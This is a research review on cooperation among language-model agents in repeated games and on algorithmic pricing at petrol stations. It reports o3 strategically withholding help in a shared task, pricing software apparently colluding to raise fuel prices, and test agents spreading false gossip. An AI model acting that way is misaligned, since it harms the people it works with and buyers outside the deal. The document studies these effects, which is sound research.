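*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, did hold back help, even though this wasn't a social dilemma and the agents could help one another without losing anything themselves. In its private reasoning, o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* attributes failures like this to deliberate choices to withhold help. The agents that performed well mostly fulfilled requests first. Temptation can't explain o3's behavior,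 because withholding help gained it nothing directly, and it seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several developers and generations. In some of its games, every model plays against the same 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Cooperation still differs between developers and between generations of models, so reasoning ability alone probably does not determine how much a model cooperates.

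## Language models whose partners change

When partners change after every round, a language model has to judge new partners by the records it sees. Tewolde and colleagues had the same models play the same games with fixed and changing partners. Changing partners cut the average score by almost half, and longer chains of records cut it further.

### The same models with fixed and changing partners

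The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All date from 2024 or 2025. They played the benchmark's four dilemmas, with three runs of each combination. The benchmark contains more than 50,000 decisions.

In the repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues set δ to 0.8 and made three past rounds visible. They ran 15 rounds of each game and weighted each round by its probability of taking place, so that random variation in game length would not affect the results.

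When partners changed, the players formed new random groups after every round. The higher-order records also covered the players a new partner had recently met, and the players those players had met.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The figures for single games are rescaled from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
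|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fixed partner | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| New partner every round, first-order records | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| New partner every round, higher-order records | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

In single rounds, all the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it contributed about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Most of the cooperation in the other rows must therefore come from the prospect of later rounds.

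Three runs are too few to say much about any one pair of models. But in each game, the average gap between a fixed partner and changing partners with first-order records is more than three times its standard error.

The fall resembles the one Duffy and Ochs found among students, who cooperated 63% of the time in experienced fixed pairs and less than 20% of the time with changing partners and first-order records. At the same δ of 0.9, the models scored 0.84 in the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners and 0.32 with changing partners.

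### Differences between the games

Cooperation fell least in the trust game and most in the traveler's dilemma, where it almost vanished. The patience needed for cooperation between fixed partners doesn't explain this difference, since the trust game requires the most and the traveler's dilemma the least.

Part of this pattern comes from how the scale works. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score is the weighted share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, it depends only on the investor. The two players end up with $20 between them if the investor adds money, whether or not the owner shares it, and $8 if the investor doesn't. A score of 0.67 therefore means investors added money about two-thirds of the time. It doesn't directly measure how often owners shared, although owners are the ones who need patience.

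In a single round, an investor does better by adding money if the owner shares at least half the time. The high score suggests that owners often shared, but it could be just as high if some investors had kept paying owners who cheated them.

The scale is harsher in the traveler's dilemma because the sellers' combined earnings are always twice the lower price. If one seller names 5 and the other names 2, the round scores 0. If each seller independently named 5 in 41% of rounds, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 2 in the rest, the score would be only 0.17. The actual score was 0.04, so the models must also have named high prices less often than they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

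The risk of trusting the other player can't explain this reluctance. The confidence a player needs in its partner predicted people's cooperation better than the patience threshold did. But with a fixed partner at δ = 0.8, the traveler's dilemma requires only about 13% confidence if the alternative is to name 2 every round, compared with 25% in the prisoner's dilemma.

The first round offers better evidence, because no player has a record yet. With changing partners, the models other than the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did so even with a fixed partner. Much of the cooperation in these games was therefore missing before players had any records to misread.

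In the stag hunt, a coordination game, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets less than one who settles for a hare. By contrast with games that reward defection, a hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who hunts the stag, so punishment isn't needed to deter that. With changing partners, the models averaged 4.96 points with first-order records and 4.89 with higher-order ones, out of the 5 they could get by hunting the stag together. They averaged 4.79 with a fixed partner and 3.67 in a single round.

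Changing partners did no harm when the players only had to coordinate. The models could evidently handle the game's format and records well enough to settle on the better outcome. They had much more trouble when cooperation depended on strangers punishing one another's defections.

### Possible causes of the fall

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave for their decisions. With changing partners, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, a higher share than under any other arrangement. This uncertainty was reasonable, since the next partner could be any of six quite different models. But the explanations don't prove that uncertainty caused the decisions.

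The models also did little to reward past cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They did defect 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, which should discourage cheating. Reciprocity occasionally appeared in the models' explanations when partners were fixed, but never when partners changed.

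Punishing defectors doesn't make cooperation worthwhile if cooperators also fare badly. Suppose partners in the prisoner's dilemma react only to a player's last move. Even if they never cooperate with known defectors, they must cooperate with known cooperators at least 62.5% of the time to make cooperation worthwhile at δ = 0.8.

The comparison with partners who had no history has a weakness, though, because players lack a history only in the first round, before anyone has cheated them. After being cheated a few times, the models may have become less cooperative toward everyone, whatever their current partner had done.

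In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about the benchmark, Tewolde suggests that the players lacked a shared norm for reading the records. The benchmark shows them raw histories and leaves each model to decide what counts as good behavior. One model might excuse a defection against a defector, while another treats every defection alike. A player then can't predict how its next partner will judge it, so it has less reason to protect its record.

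In theory, higher-order records should help with this problem because they show whether a defection was a punishment. Tewolde suspects that the extra information cluttered the prompt. Each past round branches into the earlier rounds of the players involved, so the same encounter can appear several times from different players' perspectives.

However, the evidence that higher-order records do harm is weak. Almost two-thirds of the gap between the two kinds of record comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of δ and history length. First-order records did better in three and higher-order records in two.

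Tewolde and colleagues prove that agents with changing partners can sustain cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, but the proof uses the standing rule, which needs higher-order records of unlimited length. For first-order records, or for histories that stop after a few rounds, they prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists, and its threats need not be credible. The models in the experiment had only these shorter records.

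### A strange effect of the continuation probability

Tewolde and colleagues also report that changing partners worked better when another round was less likely (a lower δ). Theory predicts the opposite, because a good record is less valuable when there is less chance of using it. The table gives the scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
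| Changing partners, first-order records | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, higher-order records | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The decline is steady only with first-order records, and the scoring method could explain much of it. Each round is weighted by its chance of taking place, so early rounds make up more of the score when δ is low. If cooperation falls during a game, a lower δ raises the score even if the models behave identically.

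For example, suppose that at every δ the models cooperate 80% of the time in the first round, 60% in the second, 40% in the third and 30% from then on. Over an endless series of rounds, their scores would be 0.53 at δ = 0.7, 0.46 at 0.8 and 0.39 at 0.9. This drop is about two-thirds of the decline in the table. Cooperation probably did fade over the rounds, since the models were most willing to cooperate with partners who had no history. Comparing the same round at different values of δ would show whether any real effect of δ remains.

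Cooperation was also higher with shorter histories. With first-order records, the score was 0.49 when two rounds were visible and 0.42 when four were. With higher-order records, the scores were 0.54 and 0.41. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, between fixed partners, longer histories often reduce cooperation.

### Missing comparisons

In the benchmark, models with changing partners also have a more complicated history to read. Instead of a short record of one relationship, they read about many encounters between players they may never meet. Some of the fall could come from this harder reading rather than from the loss of a lasting partner. Giving fixed pairs equally complicated records would help separate the two effects.

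Tewolde and colleagues also didn't test changing partners without any records. The closest comparison is the single round, where the score was 0.072, so records probably helped in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, the scores with records were no higher than in a single round.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of all six models and increased the shares of the more successful ones over 1,000 steps. With fixed partners, the average score rose from 0.587 to 0.992. Models that cooperated well with one another replaced those that didn't, even in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where the starting scores were low.

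Without repetition, selection instead lowered the score from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o's occasional cooperation left it worse off than the others. Tewolde and colleagues didn't run the simulation for changing partners. It requires each model's payoff against each other model, and these payoffs aren't well defined when how a player is treated depends on its earlier encounters with everyone else. The figure of 0.992 therefore doesn't show how selection would affect cooperation when partners change.

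In the public goods game, selection among changing partners might favor free riders. With changing partners and first-order records, the two Gemini versions, which were less inclined to free-ride in the first round, earned the least, at about 1.01 points each, while Qwen3-30B earned the most, at 1.22. With higher-order records, both Gemini versions earned less than the 1 point they would have earned if nobody had contributed. But with fixed partners, the Gemini version without reasoning earned more than any other model. These payoffs would also shift as the mix of models changed.

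### Mediators and contracts

Two other arrangements in the benchmark raised cooperation without any later rounds, so they can work between strangers who will never meet again.

In the first, players can hand their decision to a mediator that follows a plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 points by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If your partner defects, you get 1 point whether you delegate or defect yourself.

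A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2 points. A player who cooperates then gets 2 points whatever the other does, and a player who defects gets 1, so cooperation is the better choice even for someone who cares only about the current round.

In the experiment, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A contract also needed every player's signature to take effect.

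| | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because they worked much better in the public goods game, but a fixed partner worked best in the trust game. After the simulated selection, all three came close to full cooperation, with scores of 1.000 for mediators and 0.999 for contracts.

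Weaker models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator, even when the winning plan made it worthwhile. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the best move but chose at random to stay unpredictable. Contracts left the models less to work out once everyone had signed. Designing a contract was harder in the trust game, where the proposals of every model except Claude made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time.

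Contracts can also divide the gains from cooperation so unevenly that one player ends up worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's low average to it sometimes being too generous, though its results varied a lot between runs.

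Both arrangements can work without patient players, but they have other requirements. A mediator needs the power to act for the players, who must be able to rely on it to follow its published plan. A contract needs verifiable actions, enforceable payments, and payoffs that one player can transfer to another. Two anonymous agents on an open network may have none of these. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these versions, since the voting stage may have helped mediators and contracts, and a reputation system with an agreed norm might do better.

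In the same post, he describes another way for strangers to cooperate, based on how similarly they make decisions. If two players know they usually choose alike, each may see its own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate. Language models generally cooperated more when the experimenters told them their partner was more similar. But they did so about as much when the similarity score came from random controls as when it came from a meaningful test, so they would be easy to mislead.

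### Strangers with and without gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models with changing partners, first without any records and then with public gossip. The benchmark does not include this comparison.

Zhu and colleagues mainly used the donation game, in which one player decides whether to give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The players then switch roles and find new partners, so each donor is a recipient in the next round and no pair meets twice. If everyone refuses to help players who have refused others, a donor who refuses saves c but loses b one round later. Donating is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. They set δ at 0.99.

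Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated. GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. In the version with gossip, the recipient sent everyone a message about what the donor had done, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Donation rates rose to between 60% and 100%, and the average across the eight models from about 6% to 86%.

This supports the view that records matter a lot when partners change, because both versions used the same rule for matching players. It also agrees with the benchmark's single-round results, in which recent models defected when nobody could hold them to account. But the benefit of information was much larger than expected from the benchmark.

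One likely reason is that gossip includes a judgment. A recipient who writes that a donor behaved selfishly tells the audience both what happened and how to regard it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the players were given a shared meaning for the two signals. Even with a shared meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. This is some of the best evidence for Tewolde's suggestion that the players in his benchmark lacked a common norm.

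Zhu and colleagues also tested each model among copies of itself, which are likely to judge a defection in the same way, whereas the benchmark's six different players had to interpret one another's moves. The donation game may also be easier because only one player acts in each encounter, which makes a refusal to help simpler to interpret than two simultaneous moves.

Cooperation in the donation game generally rose with δ, especially among reasoning models, as theory predicts. When the models knew the number of rounds, donating was not in their interest, and the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept donating. The reasoning models thus seemed to cooperate when it was in their interest. This is more favorable to reasoning than the earlier claim that it simply makes models less cooperative.

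Zhu and colleagues tested whether liars could exploit gossip by adding two players who always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest players still earned more than the liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience. In another test, players gradually stopped helping a single silent defector as complaints about it accumulated. Each player made only about four donation decisions in the main experiment, so these short games don't show whether a gossip system would stay reliable over hundreds of encounters.

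### Reputation scores and mixed groups

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied five small open models, three of which reason before answering. In one test, a model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and 5. The score had gone up a point each time the stranger cooperated in the past and down a point each time it defected.

The models cooperated more with strangers who had high scores than with those who had low scores, by 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the others. When the prompt included a notice that future opponents would see the model's choice, cooperation rose by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 among the others.

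Even small models can therefore use a reputation if it comes as one number with a clear rule behind it. That fits the explanation that raw histories without a shared norm made cooperation harder in the benchmark. But these were isolated questions, and no future partner rewarded or punished the answers. When the choice was private, defecting earned more against any stranger, so favoring strangers with high scores can't have been a way to earn more points and looks more like a habit of treating good people well.

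In a separate test, five copies of a model formed a group, and every pair played a ten-round match before changing partners. The players knew how long each match would last. They also saw what had happened in earlier matches but couldn't tell whom they had played. Partners changed only between matches, so the results provide little evidence about the rematching in the benchmark.

Jung and colleagues told some players to be "resilient cooperators", who forgive occasional defections and don't cheat near the end. They measured how the other players' cooperation changed when two of the five had this instruction. The table compares this change with the results of a test in which the fixed partners were generous or extortionate programs. A large number in the first column means that the model cooperated much more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones.

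| | Response to a generous rather than an extortionate partner | Change in others' cooperation with two resilient cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 points | +12 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 points | +1 point |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7 points | −9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 points | −12 points |

The two models that responded most to a partner's behavior also gained most from having cooperators in the group. This makes sense because reliable cooperators can encourage cooperation only in models that adjust to them. Llama, which cooperated more with extortionate programs than with generous ones, became less cooperative when the group contained more cooperators. Five small models are too few to establish a general rule.

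Jung and colleagues describe the reasoning models as short-sighted. In its written reasoning, Qwen often estimated the chance that its partner would cooperate and then worked out which move earned more in that round. Defecting always earns more in this calculation because the calculation treats the partner's behavior as fixed, much as independent reinforcement learners do.

A one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total raised Qwen's response to generous partners from 53 to 80 percentage points and made cooperation in mixed groups last longer. The same reminder had little effect on Llama. Qwen, at least, seems to have been able to think about later rounds but didn't do so without being prompted.

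### Selection among changing partners

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, came closest to running the selection test that the benchmark leaves out. They put 12 copies of a model into a donation game in which each player started with 10 units. Donors could give away any amount, and recipients got double. No two players met more than once, but donors could see how a recipient had recently treated others.

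After 12 rounds, the six richest players survived. Six new players then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet players became more cooperative over the generations, while Gemini 1.5 Flash players showed little lasting improvement and GPT-4o players grew more distrustful. Letting players spend resources to punish others raised Claude's scores further but didn't help the other two models.

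Cooperation among changing partners can therefore survive selection, at least in some groups. The successful Claude strategies used information about how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, whereas in the benchmark such higher-order records seemed to do more harm than good. However, the Claude players were copies of one model and could read the strategies of earlier survivors, which gave them a way to develop a shared norm. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so a group's early strategies may have mattered a lot.

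Selection worked against cooperation in one respect, because only the richest half survived and a donor who gave up 5 units gave 10 to a rival for survival. Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a game of fixed length, but Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell the players how many rounds there would be, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last one.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. Even if the survivors were chosen at random, new players might write more generous strategies each time because of how the model rewrites what it reads. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the original design can't rule this out, and adds a neutral condition without selection to its own experiment for that reason. A similar control in the donation game would show whether selecting players for success in earlier rounds made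 the Claude groups more cooperative.

*How Large Language Models Judge and Influence Human Cooperation* (Pires et al., 2025) examines how language models assign reputations to players in a donation game and whether the resulting norms encourage cooperation. If different models judge the same defection differently, a reputation system that works among copies of one model could fail among different models.

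## Algorithms and agents in real markets

Researchers who study real markets can't choose who interacts with whom, as they can in an experiment. The best field evidence comes from sellers who use pricing software and compete with the same rivals for years.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

A petrol station competes with the same few neighbors for as long as they all stay open. In Germany it can also see their prices almost immediately, because stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. Forecourt Trader, a trade magazine, reports that German stations used to change their prices twice a day and now change them 20 times or more.

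Stations are patient enough to sustain high prices. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year values a euro earned an hour from now at about 0.99999 euros today, so even a mild price war can cost a station more than it gains by undercutting a rival before the rival responds. But constant competition is also an equilibrium, and it is still an open question whether software moves stations from low prices to high ones.

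Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers inferred this from their prices. In their 2021 working paper with the same title, they tracked how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. This gave them 3,323 adopters among about 16,000 stations, and more than half of the shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017.

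Stations that adopted the software tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and a simple comparison showed almost no effect on margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted. Head offices often help with training and costs, and their decisions shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarizes the version that the journal accepted, reports about 15%.

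The most informative comparison is between postcodes with exactly two stations. The table shows the 2021 estimates of how average margins changed, in cents per liter, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | −0.8 (0.8) | +3.2 (1.2) |
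| First six months | 0.0 (0.1) | +0.6 (0.4) |
| Seven to twelve months | +0.1 (0.1) | +1.2 (0.6) |
| After a year | −0.1 (0.3) | +3.9 (1.8) |

Margins rose by about 38% when both stations adopted, mostly after the first year, but didn't change significantly when only one did. The 2024 article reports the same pattern for markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if all of them adopted. The 2021 figures include only about 100 postcodes where both stations adopted. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 10% to 66%, so we can be more confident that margins rose than of how much they rose.

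### Whether the stations punished price cuts

When both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became 18 percentage points more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, but not more likely to follow a price increase. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. This practically stopped once both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues conclude that undercutting was no longer profitable because the rival always followed. This fits the folk theorem, since a station that cheats has very little time to profit if its rival responds within minutes.

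Part of this result comes from the method, because response time was one of the measures used to identify adopters. But that wouldn't explain why stations followed price cuts and not increases. The undercutting estimates are also imprecise. The estimated fall after a year was 21 percentage points, although undercutting could only have fallen by about 10.

Assad and colleagues consider several other explanations:

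- **Better forecasts.** Software might raise margins simply by predicting demand or wholesale costs better. A station with no competitor in its postcode should then gain too, but such stations saw no significant change in their average margins. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate for these stations is too imprecise to rule out the gain that other adopters made. It is more telling that a lone adopter in a two-station market gained nothing.
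- **Failure to learn to compete.** Software that never learned to undercut would probably produce high margins from the start, and these might fall later. In Germany they rose slowly. But in the simulations by Arslan and colleagues, permanent rivals' estimates of what each price earns may have drifted upward together without any punishment, and that would take time as well.
- **Faster reactions.** According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. In the German two-station markets, a single adopter had no such effect on its rival's margins.
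- **Shared software.** Two stations might use the same provider, which could coordinate their prices. Nobody outside the industry knows who uses which provider, so the researchers can't exclude this. If it is true, a change of rivals would make little difference as long as the new rival used the same software.

It is also somewhat unclear what the stations adopted. A German trade magazine wrote that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available since the summer of 2017, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. The 2021 measures were partly based on what a2i advertised. The later version used a different set, including how strongly prices responded to oil prices and local weather.

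The time stations took to reach higher margins is hard to reconcile with the simulations. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed more than 500,000 rounds before their profits changed much. German adopters changed their prices about nine times a day, and at that rate 500,000 price changes would take about 150 years. But real software may train on past data, make many decisions that leave the price unchanged, or learn in some other way. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that margins in Germany took a couple of years to rise, which is similar to the time taken in an earlier case of collusion between human price setters. It warns that such discrepancies may cast doubt on both the simulations' relevance and the field evidence.

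### Evidence from Sweden, online shops and the courts

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on exactly which software each Swedish station used between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak. This may be consistent with the German result, because with so few AI stations, most of them probably competed with stations that didn't use AI, and in Germany a lone adopter gained nothing either.

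Simple rules may be enough for quick retaliation. Three of Sweden's four major chains used rule-based software from outside providers. Friberg found that algorithms seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did in markets where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive.

Software can also start price wars. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, firms that began to use automatic repricing cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to get competitors to follow, and the study finds that these work. Programmers supplied this cooperative move, so the software didn't have to discover it. A firm that raises its price first loses sales, so doing this makes most sense when the same rivals will be there to follow.

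The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar accusation when it sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company used a secret algorithm to find products on which rivals tended to match its prices, raised those prices, and kept them high once rivals followed. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the case is ongoing and Amazon rejects the allegations.

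Other lawsuits concern shared software. Renters have accused landlords of coordinating through a program called RealPage, and hotel guests in Las Vegas made a similar claim about one called Rainmaker. The hotels defeated the claim on appeal in August 2025, according to a Reuters report linked by the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank. These cases are about whether a common provider coordinated its customers, so we can't learn from them whether repeated competition alone is enough to keep prices high.

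### When cooperation harms buyers

The payoff table in a prisoner's dilemma covers everyone who matters, but a table for two petrol stations leaves out the drivers, so collusion at their expense looks like successful cooperation. In the 2021 estimates, prices rose by 4 cents a liter when both stations adopted the software, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank.

Even an offer that sounds generous can have this effect. In 2015, Shell promised its German loyalty-card holders that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. A rival that cut its price could then expect to win fewer of Shell's customers, so it had less reason to cut. Assad and colleagues cite two studies that found the promise quickly raised average petrol prices. (Their own results hold when they leave Shell stations out.)

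Buyers may therefore benefit when a change of rivals breaks up this kind of cooperation and lowers prices. In Arslan and colleagues' simulations, sellers who kept changing rivals earned much less than those with a permanent one. The Swedish fuel market has had little turnover of this kind. According to the Swedish Competition Authority (2024), four companies sell about three-quarters of the fuel, their market shares have been stable, no significant competitor has entered, and they follow one another's prices closely. The Authority's *Summary of Conclusions* (2024) adds that more competition could lower prices. But a new entrant would also increase the number of sellers, so a fall in prices wouldn't show that the change of rivals caused it. The German and Swedish software studies can't show this effect either, because they compare stations by the software they use and not by how long their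 rivals stay.

Competition law offers limited protection. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a firm breaks no law by adopting pricing software on its own, because the authorities look for explicit communication between competitors. They suggest that regulators could test software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Such a test might miss software that colludes with its usual rival if the regulator pairs it with an unfamiliar opponent. In a study by Eschenbaum and colleagues, learners charged high prices with their training partners but not with strangers.

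The same concern applies to language models that trade for different users. Tewolde argues that tests of cooperation should identify who benefits and who loses. His group is now studying whether arrangements that help agents cooperate also make harmful collusion easier.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which the company's Claude language models did all the trading. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude agents what they wanted to buy and sell. For one week, the agents posted offers and negotiated in the company's chat system without checking with their users. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. The employees carried out the deals from only one version, 186 in total, worth just over $4,000.

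Most agents probably had few repeat partners. The average agent took part in about five deals, and 69 agents can form 2,346 pairs. If they had paired up at random, only about seven of the 186 deals would have been between agents who had already traded with each other. Anthropic's main text gives no figure for repeat deals and doesn't describe what the agents remembered from earlier negotiations. The agents had a lasting identity, since each carried its user's name, but the text mentions no ratings or other records of past conduct.

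The agents also had little opportunity to cheat. After two agents agreed on a price, the employees exchanged the goods in person, so an agent could bargain hard but couldn't take the money and keep the snowboard. The users also already knew one another, so even if two agents never met again, the people they represented might still see each other at work every day. One user asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers.

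Direct reciprocity may not protect people who don't notice a bad deal, because they can't respond to it, however long they keep the same partner. In two of the four versions of the experiment, Anthropic randomly gave each user either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet users rated the deals as equally fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Haiku's users weren't cheated, since Opus only bargained better, but a public record of prices might still help people in their position more than a lasting relationship would.

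### Identities and records for agents

Larger markets would need a way to tell agents apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes three tools for this:

- Identity binding checks the identity of a person or organization and links it to an agent or to its actions. The identity doesn't have to be public.
- Certification gives assurance about how a particular agent behaves and what properties it has.
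- An agent ID holds information about one particular running copy of an agent, and can bring the other two together.

Identity binding matters most for repeated games because it could make a bad record follow a user who starts a new agent under another name. Certification deals with cases where a user replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the name, so the agent's record may no longer predict what it will do.

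Two proposals from 2026 also add reputations. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes storing agents' reputation scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Each agent would have separate scores for different kinds of task, since one that reviews code well may write poor fiction. Misbehavior would leave a lasting, cryptographically signed record. An agent could also use its reputation as collateral for a loan, and would lose reputation if it didn't repay. In theory, this deters default only if the reputation is worth more than the loan, so it does little to deter a newcomer with no reputation to lose.

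*AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a reputation system for AI agents that write, review and audit software. An agent's reputation cards would depend on the type of work and how the work was verified. Rules based on these cards would determine, for example, what checks a change needs before it goes into a shared program.

Neither design is in use. Both focus on whether an agent did its job well, and even with a secure ledger, a score for completed tasks doesn't distinguish an agent that defects as punishment from one that cheats.

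None of these studies measured how partner turnover affects cooperation between deployed agents, and Tewolde says he still hopes to test agent markets. Researchers could measure this effect with parallel markets like Anthropic's, keeping trading partners together in one copy and reshuffling them in another. The agents would also have to be able to break their agreements.
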